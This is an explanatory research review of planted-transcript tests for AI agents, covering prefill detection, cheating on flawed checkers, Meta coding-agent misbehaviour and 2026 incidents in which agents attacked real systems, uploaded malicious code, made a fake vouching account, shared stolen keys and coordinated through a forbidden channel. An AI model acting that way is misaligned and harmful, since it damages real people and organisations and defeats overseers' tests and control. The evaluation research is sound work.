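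The test software introduced another clue when it reloaded GPT-5.2's saved messages, sometimes adding a hidden tag with a string of code to the end of each one. The researchers' transcript viewer didn't show the tag, but the tested model received it. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. On ordinary chats, removing the tags lowered its attribution rate (apparently the share of transcripts it disowned) from 34% to 10%. On coding transcripts, the rate rose by about 9 points, but with only 47 transcripts in each condition, chance could easily explain the increase.

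#### How rarely models bring it up

In another experiment, 14 models received the same 198 conversations, some with one of the assistant's turns replaced, and were asked how likely it was that a given turn had been replaced. Opus 4.6 did best, rating a random replaced turn as more likely to have been replaced than a random original one about 80% of the time. GPT-4o and two smaller OpenAI models did worse than guessing. The original turns came from public datasets, so the experiment tests whether a model can spot a turn that doesn't match the others, not whether it recognises its own writing.

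When told only to continue, every model mentioned tampering in less than 1% of cases. In one case, a conversation about a Holocaust denier contained an inserted passage about a programming tool. Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance of tampering at 100% when asked, but when told to continue, it carried on as if the passage weren't there.

Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 post on edited reasoning by Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues, titled *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering* ("CoT" is chain of thought). That finding fits the results here for models not prompted to look for tampering, but not Sonnet 4.5's 89% when asked directly.

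### Why the sabotage test found so little

UK AISI found low prefill awareness in all four Claude models in its sabotage continuation test. This seems hard to reconcile with the other study's finding that a model disowned 88% of misconduct histories. Robert Kirk and Alexandra Souly worked on both studies. In an earlier post with two colleagues, they had described prefill awareness as inconsistent and shallow (Africa, Souly and colleagues, *Prefill awareness*).

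Differences between the models can explain only part of the gap. The 88% figure is for Opus 4.5, which was not among the institute's four models. But Opus 4.6 was one of the four, and it was the best of the 14 models at spotting replaced turns, so this newer Claude model has at least some of the ability.

The questions could explain more of the difference. When Wang and colleagues asked about the misconduct histories, they compared the histories to a prefill attack and demanded an immediate one-word answer. On their harmless agent transcripts, nearly every model fell to about chance when the question didn't raise the possibility of insertion. Counting only the times models mention insertion unprompted would give an even lower score. The same model could therefore score close to zero or close to 88%, depending on how the evaluator asks.

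The transcripts differ too. The institute used Claude Code and refined each history, which should have removed some of the clues. The single-step test also used refined histories, but Gemini wrote them, and in the Claude family, rephrasing by another model raised detection the most.

The missing control seems to me the most likely single reason the gap is so large, because Opus 4.5 scored no better than chance on the harmless versions of the same tasks. If so, the institute's low figure is the better estimate of how well Claude models recognise planted agent histories, though it applies only to histories made with that much care. Giving the same models both sets of histories, with the same question, would show how much each difference matters.

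### Whether models claim planted harmful answers

The wording of the question and the content of the text also matter in open-weight models. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested ten of them (3 to 70 billion parameters) on 1,085 harmful requests. They planted the opening of a compliant answer, let the model finish it, and then asked Lindsey's question about whether it had meant to say that. When the planted opening had changed whether the model refused, the models said they had intended the resulting answer 25.3% of the time on average.

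That doesn't mean that they recognised the other 75%, because some models also disown answers that nobody has touched. The researchers therefore compare the two rates:

recognition gap = P(claims the answer | nothing planted) − P(claims the answer | opening planted)

Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, at 74 points. It claimed about 87% of its untouched answers as its own, and 13% of the planted ones. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had gaps close to zero or negative.

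Even a large gap may not show that a model recognises text it did not write. In these cases the untouched answer was usually a refusal and the planted one was harmful, so a model that denies writing anything harmful would also show a large gap. Nguyen and colleagues checked this by planting harmless, irrelevant openings of the same length. The gap vanished in the Qwen models, which had evidently been reacting to harm. It remained in the two Gemma models, so they were reacting to something else about the planted text, perhaps only its irrelevance.

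An experiment on the models' weights supports this reading. Earlier research had found a pattern in the activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and that models need to refuse. Nguyen and colleagues changed the weights of six models so that they could no longer produce this pattern, and the recognition gap fell to within 6 points of zero in all six. The refusal mechanism therefore seems to account for most of what looked like recognition. However, removing a random pattern also closed part of the gap in four of the models, so other damage to a model can have a similar effect.

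The researchers also asked, "Did anyone tamper with your response?" The three larger Qwen models almost always answered no, whether or not anyone had. Qwen3-14B would say that it had not intended a harmful answer and also deny that anyone had tampered with it. Evaluators who asked only one of the questions would reach opposite conclusions about the same model, depending on which one they chose.

Training the models to answer the first question correctly widened the gap in every model with at least 8 billion parameters. It didn't improve their answers to the second question, and it made most models more likely to go along with planted openings, by up to 29 percentage points. Teaching models to report tampering is therefore not a safe way to protect them from it, at least with the methods in this study.

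### Which way recognition biases a continuation rate

A model that recognises that it did not write the planted sabotage can drop it without giving up any plan of its own. It may also conclude that it is being tested. Both would lower the continuation rate and make disclosure easier, since the model can report someone else's misconduct without incriminating itself. Khullar and colleagues found that models are lenient towards their own work, which is consistent with these effects.

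The size of the bias depends on how often recognition occurs. If the model recognises the planted text in a share d of rollouts, the measured rate is

measured rate = d × (rate when it recognises the text) + (1 − d) × (rate when it doesn't)

In the worst case, a model never continues once it has recognised the text. If d is the share of rollouts in which it recognises the text, the rate among the remaining rollouts is the measured rate divided by 1 − d. A measured rate of 5% becomes 5.6% if d is 10%, 7.7% if d is 35%, and 42% if d is 88%. The corrected rate therefore depends heavily on whether the institute's low figure or the 88% is closer to the truth. If none of 500 independent rollouts continues, the upper bound on the rate is 0.6%, but if the model recognised the text in 88% of them, only 60 are informative and the bound is 5%.

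The calculation assumes that recognised and unrecognised rollouts are otherwise alike, which is doubtful because the histories that models recognise are probably the cruder ones. An evaluator also can't get d just by asking the model afterwards, because the question may prompt a suspicion that the model didn't have while it was working.

Two results on harmless preferences support a downward bias. When Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 that some of its text might be planted, it resisted the planted text 17 to 45 percentage points more often, but it also departed from 12% of its genuine earlier turns, up from 1%. When they made the planted text harder to detect, the Claude models resisted it somewhat less often.

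Recognition can also raise the rate. A model that believes the user wrote the planted text may take it as a sign of what the user wants. Opus 4.5 followed 28% of all planted openings and then disowned them, and these were most of the openings it disowned. If the history looks like fiction, the model may continue it as fiction. For sabotage, recognition seems more likely to bias the rate downward, since a model has little reason to complete serious misconduct that it believes someone inserted. The preference experiments can't establish this, however.

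In a real handover, the new agent continues text it didn't write and may notice this. So if a study aims to predict what happens when one agent takes over another's work, the model's recognising that it didn't write the earlier text doesn't always distort the result. A clue that real handovers lack, such as a tag left by the test software, would distort it.

### Remedies

The easiest precaution is to read the exact text the model receives rather than what a transcript viewer displays. That would have revealed the hidden tags immediately. Evaluators can also use the same tool-call format, spacing and method of shortening long outputs in planted and genuine transcripts.

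Matching the model's style worked well in the one setting where Wang and colleagues tried it. They showed the tested model five of its own normal answers, then had it write the text to be planted. Opus 4.5's detection rates for the three places fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%, and Sonnet 4.5's rate for planted reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. However, this method relies on the tested model to write the text, and a safe model may refuse to write a convincing account of its own sabotage. If an evaluator uses another model instead, the text will be in a foreign style, and instructing that model to imitate the tested one may not help. In the experiment with 14 models, turns written in imitation of another model's style looked slightly more suspicious to several of them.

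Style-matching also leaves resistance mostly intact. If a model drops planted sabotage because the work is sabotage, matching the style shouldn't change that. If resistance fell sharply after better style-matching, that would suggest the earlier good score had depended on the model recognising that it hadn't written the text.

Planting the model's own text avoids detection only if the text comes from the same situation. Opus 4.5 detected about a third of the planted reasoning that it had written on request in another conversation. A transcript cut from one of the model's real sessions has no such mismatch between text and situation. If no real session contains the misconduct, evaluators might start from a harmless one and change as little as possible, such as one edit and the sentence explaining it.

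Evaluators should report detection and resistance separately, whatever text they plant. A combined score would hide whether a model that abandoned misconduct thought the mistake was its own or someone else's, and only the first case is much evidence of how it would handle its own misconduct. Evaluators should also report a false-alarm rate alongside the detection rate, by asking the model the same question about its own transcripts of similar length, format and success. If there are no transcripts of genuine misconduct, the model's own harmless work on the same tasks is an imperfect substitute. It can't show how the model would respond to its own sabotage, but it would reveal a model that disowns everything it is shown.

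## Comparison with unprompted behaviour and real incidents

A company could use a planted-state test to estimate rates of behaviour in ordinary use, such as how often a model that has begun to sabotage its work will carry on, or to rank its models by those rates. The ranking can be right even if every estimated rate is wrong by a factor of ten, and a company choosing between two models may need only the ranking.

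Checking either prediction requires cases that nobody planted. UK AISI has no such cases of sabotage, because its unprompted test found none. OpenAI could compare its forecasts from production conversations with real use, but those forecasts started from ordinary chats. The closest direct check involved a small model that was learning to cheat on coding problems.

### Estimated and observed rates of cheating

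EleutherAI used coding problems whose automatic checkers have known flaws. One checker, for example, skips every test if the submitted code contains a certain comment. Each problem includes a hint about the flaw, and the model counts as cheating if its code passes the flawed checker but fails a sound one. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model, on examples of cheating, saved checkpoints during training, and tested them on kinds of cheating that the training had left out.

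The planted reasoning had to lead towards cheating but still resemble the model's own. To get it, the researchers used a second copy of the model, which they call the donor:

1. Train the donor on problems paired directly with cheating solutions, with no reasoning in between.
2. Have the donor reason about the problems and solve them. It cheated in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning generally showed that it meant to.
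3. Plant the opening words of that reasoning in the model under study and let the model finish.

The donor's training data contained no reasoning, so its reasoning should have kept the original model's style. At the first checkpoint, EleutherAI compared the donor's openings with ones from a donor from another model family (Qwen) and ones that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote on request. The comparison used log-probability, which measures how likely the model is to produce a given text. Values closer to zero mean the text is more likely.

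| Source of the opening | Log-probability, 5 words | Cheating, 5 words | Log-probability, 100 words | Cheating, 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor from the same model | −15.8 | 4.1% | −145.9 | 18.6% |
| Donor from another family | −44.5 | 3.8% | −264.9 | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −28.8 | 0.5% | −327.9 | 0.9% |

The donor's openings were the most natural and led to the most cheating, but at a log-probability of −15.8, the model would write those five words only about once in 7 million attempts. EleutherAI corrected for this rarity with importance sampling. It compared the estimates with the rate of cheating when nothing was planted, using 64 attempts per problem at the early checkpoints and 3 at the late ones.

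| Checkpoint | Estimate from planted reasoning | Observed rate with nothing planted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were too low by factors of 60 to almost 100,000. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the observed rate rose by half. The late estimates were the right order of magnitude, but two exceeded 100%, which is impossible for a probability. A few results with very large weights can produce such estimates.

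The early estimates failed mainly because the planted reasoning represented the wrong kind of cheating. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind the unplanted cases for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 cases contained no such word, because the model had reasoned innocently and happened to write code that fooled the checker. By checkpoint 44, only 17% of 192 cases lacked such words, and in the rest the first one typically appeared about 40% of the way through the reasoning. The planted openings usually pointed towards cheating from the start. If agents mostly weaken safety tests through carelessness, an evaluator who plants "nobody will check" before the coding agent weakens a test could make the same mistake.

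Four kinds of cheating, mostly more elaborate ones, first appeared unprompted at checkpoint 25. Their estimated rate was close to the observed rate at that checkpoint (0.08% against 0.10%), but only a fifth of the observed rate at the next. One good match among so many poor ones is weak evidence that the method works better for deliberate cheating.

The change in the estimates over time was more useful than their level. EleutherAI tried to predict from the first two or three checkpoints which kinds of cheating would eventually exceed a rate of 10%. The donor's openings scored 1, those of the donor from another family 0.82, and Claude's 0.52, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. But the task was easy because eight of the ten cases that stayed below 10% came from models trained without cheating examples, so the method mostly had to detect which model was learning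 to cheat. Within the cheating model, the early estimates were only slightly lower for the kinds of cheating that appeared late than for those that appeared early.

### Bad states in everyday coding sessions

Cheating was rare at EleutherAI's early checkpoints, but deployed agents enter less dramatic bad states all the time. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, examined nearly 43,000 sessions in which developers at Meta used a coding agent. An automatic classifier found misbehaviour in 29% of them. Some sessions contained more than one kind:

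| Misbehaviour | All sessions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not following instructions | 16.0% | 18.7% | 13.2% |
| Repeated tool errors | 14.0% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| Changes nobody requested | 6.6% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Going round in loops | 5.2% | 2.2% | 3.6% |

The researchers required at least 80% of the classifier's positive results to be correct, so up to a fifth of these cases may be false positives. They don't report how many cases the classifier missed.

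These states look quite different from planted sabotage. In one session, a developer asked for a review with a particular tool in its thorough mode, and the agent ignored the tool and started reading the code itself. In others, agents repeatedly read the same unchanged file. In such histories, the agent states no bad intention, and often no single step is clearly where things went wrong. The everyday behaviour most similar to the weakened safety test is making a change that nobody requested, which occurred in about one session in 15.

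The table also shows that Opus 4.5 followed instructions better than Sonnet 4.5 but got stuck in loops more often. Planted tests of only one of these faults would therefore give a misleading overall ranking of the two models.

Meta's system also tried to correct the agents by inserting advice into their context. In sessions where it intervened once, 91% of agents stopped misbehaving and made progress over the next 15 steps. That figure overstates how well the agents recovered, because many that went wrong again needed more advice and were counted in a separate group, where about 80% recovered. Neither rate measures how often agents recover without help, which a planted test would need to predict.

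### Bad states passed on without an experimenter

Two incidents in July 2026 show agents continuing mistakes and misconduct that no evaluator had planted. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise run 122 times with seven models. The institute gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the internet, in some cases against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35.

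In the most serious case, Mythos 5 found a public software project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It tried to add malicious code to the project and created a second account to vouch for the change. The developer Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from the institute's technical paper that shows these events spanning more than 34 hours. During that time, software condensed the agent's context more than once, and the summaries may have carried its false assumptions forward. But the agent didn't always hold those assumptions. The security company NeuralTrust quotes it reasoning at one point that "GitHub is genuinely real", but it continued anyway.

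A transcript can show that a mistake continued after a summary, but not whether the summary caused it to continue. An evaluator could test this by correcting the false assumption in the summary and resuming the session from there. AISI instead combined automated scanning with expert reading, and its public account mentions no reruns.

The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The 9 runs out of 43 are therefore not independent, and they don't show that Mythos 5 has a 21% chance of starting such an attack by itself.

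The second incident involved far more agents. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and intended each agent to work alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. One agent found 14 passwords or access keys for Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, and posted them in the shared store. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents in separate evaluations then reproduced another agent's method of extracting secrets from Hugging Face and reused a key that agent had recovered.

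METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives something close to a natural continuation rate. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, looked at 533 agents that were already using the message board when the attack on Hugging Face started. Over 90% of them joined in, although their reasoning showed they knew it was outside their task. This is far above the 7% that UK AISI measured for Mythos Preview with planted sabotage, but these agents had already sought out a forbidden channel, many had been looking for ways to cheat, and they knew the messages came from other agents.

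It's unclear from the records alone how much the messages influenced the agents. They may have joined the attack because their peers had, or perhaps any agent with an impossible task and a working key would have attacked. Rerunning the agents with the messages removed would help separate these explanations, but METR couldn't query the model behind about 95% of them. OpenAI had restricted access to the model's weights after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use them either. METR also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and it found that these readers often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

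METR had already called for independent investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident and reproduce its behaviour in similar situations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### What reruns added to Anthropic's transcripts

Anthropic reran its models, and its September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. After reading the transcripts in July, Anthropic had concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation.

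For the September assessment, staff cut three of the transcripts at chosen points, changed a fact and sampled new continuations. For longer continuations, another Claude model simulated the results of tool calls. *Why did my model do that*, a study of how to diagnose odd behaviour, recommends a similar order of work, first using a model's reasoning to form hypotheses and then editing the situation to test them. It warns that it can be hard to know what an edit actually changes.

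The most serious incident involved Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, while reasoning that the site was simulated. Staff resumed the run from just before it committed to this plan, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of rollouts in which it reasoned that the target might be real rose from 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, much as before. When the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of rollouts it looked for a simulated way to do so. Its stated belief that the site was simulated therefore explained much less of its behaviour than it seemed to from the transcript.

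The reruns also made another transcript look worse. In it, an unreleased research model broke into a stranger's system, recognised the name of a real company and stopped, which a reader would probably count as recovery. When Anthropic resumed the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of rollouts. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the same reasoning kept it going each time, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

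Staff also planted sentences in this model's reasoning. It always backed off after a sentence saying the situation was real and never after one saying it was simulated. It backed off 14% of the time after a neutral control sentence, compared with 5.5% with nothing planted, which suggests that inserting any sentence may change the behaviour somewhat.

Edits to the transcript separated two explanations for why Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. The model acted against the company in 69% of unedited reruns, and in 67% after staff added a registration record showing that the company was a long-established business. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was only reading. So Opus 4.7 responded to a lack of permission but not to further evidence that the company was real.

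#### Momentum and summaries

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued partly because it had already started. It tested this by inserting a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the context, but only 55%, 45% and 40% of the time when one, two or three of its own turns followed. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied closely.

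The result fits the idea that a history of misconduct makes further misconduct more likely, but it could also arise because a model gives less weight to older messages. Placing the same amount of harmless text after the reminder would show how much of the drop comes from the misconduct.

In the assessment, staff paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after choosing its plan, the model said they might in up to 88% of answers. That share had fallen to between 5% and 25% by the time software first summarised the context, and it then dropped to almost zero. After the second summary, it jumped to about 40%. A summary can therefore strengthen or weaken a false assumption, so it is risky to generalise from a test that uses only one summary.

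Anthropic says it trusts the models' written reasoning and answers to questions more than these reruns, which researchers have less experience interpreting. But the reasoning had misled it in July. Its reruns are most convincing where they compare two versions of one transcript. The absolute rates are less reliable, because the simulated tools were imperfect and some of the misconduct may have continued harmful behaviour from earlier in the transcript.

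### Whether replayed incidents rank models correctly

Anthropic also had other Claude models take over just before the harmful actions, and separately gave them a simulated hacking exercise from the start, which allows a rough comparison between planted and fresh starts. The first three columns of figures give the approximate share of rollouts in which a model went ahead on its next turn.

| Model | From Mythos 5's record | From the research model's record | From Opus 4.7's record | Severe harm from a fresh start |
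|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 77% | 62% | 59–80% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 20% | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 15% | 25% | 18% | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 0% | Nearly 100% | 52% | 31% |
| Opus 4.7 | 33–47% | Nearly 100% | 83% | 22% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0% | 75% | 59–80% | 12% |

Mythos 5 was clearly the worst when starting fresh, but in the replays it did worst only on its own record. It did better than Opus 5 on the research model's record, although Opus 5 never went ahead when continuing from Mythos 5's record. Averaged over the three records, Opus 4.7 went ahead about as often as Mythos 5, yet it did severe harm in only 22% of fresh runs. This mismatch is partly a selection effect, because each record captures a situation in which the model that produced it went wrong.

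The replays therefore identified one of the worst models but ordered the others poorly. A handful of records is too few to rank the models more precisely. The fresh runs are also an imperfect standard, because they measured severe harm over a whole session instead of one next step, and because the program running the exercise tried to provoke misconduct. Mythos 5 was also correct when it concluded in those runs that its surroundings were simulated.

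Results also transfer poorly between kinds of misconduct. Opus 4.7 never continued planted sabotage in UK AISI's test of safety research, but it attacked the same real company in four separate runs of the same exercise.

### What a direct validation would need

None of these studies compares planted and natural arrivals at the same kind of state in the same model. For the coding agent, the state could be that it has just made a change the user had ruled out. An evaluator could then proceed as follows:

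1. Run each model from the start on many tasks, and save the transcript and all files whenever it enters the state.
2. Let those runs finish. The share in which the misconduct continues is the natural rate.
3. Resume exact copies of the saved runs in the test software. If the rate differs from the natural one by more than chance, the software is distorting the result.
4. Take runs of the same model on the same tasks that have not gone wrong, and plant the same change at about the same step, both in the transcript and in the files. Use text by the evaluator, by another model and by the tested model.
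5. Have someone who doesn't know which runs contain planted text grade them all by the same rules.

The planted and natural states should also match in how much work is left, how obvious the damage is and whether the reasoning states an intention. EleutherAI's results suggest that whether the reasoning states an intention matters a great deal. One difference would remain, because something earlier in a natural run led the model to make the change. The evaluator could measure the effect of this difference by replacing only the bad step in a natural run with planted text.

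The number of natural cases limits how small a difference such a study can detect. Suppose a model continues in 10% of natural cases and 5% of planted ones. An evaluator needs about 430 independent cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the agent enters the state in one session in 15, as with unrequested changes at Meta, about 6,500 sessions would supply the natural cases. At one session in 10,000, it would take about 4.3 million.

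Even the largest collections of transcripts may contain too few cases of serious misconduct for a useful comparison. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe as the four incidents it already knew about, which came from seven runs. These figures don't give a rate of misbehaviour, because few of the transcripts gave a model the chance to attack a real system. Evaluators could instead use models whose training has made misconduct common. EleutherAI's checkpoint 44 produced 192 natural cases of cheating. An Anthropic version of Opus 4.8, trained to exploit flaws in its tasks, attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of eight production models did. However, such training may also change how a model responds to planted text.

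Testing whether the method ranks models in the same order as their unprompted behaviour requires many models as well as many cases. With three models, the two orders would match by chance one time in six, and with five, one time in 120. The evaluator should also record the predicted order before looking at the unprompted results, because someone who can choose among several kinds of planted text afterwards is likely to find one that matches by chance.
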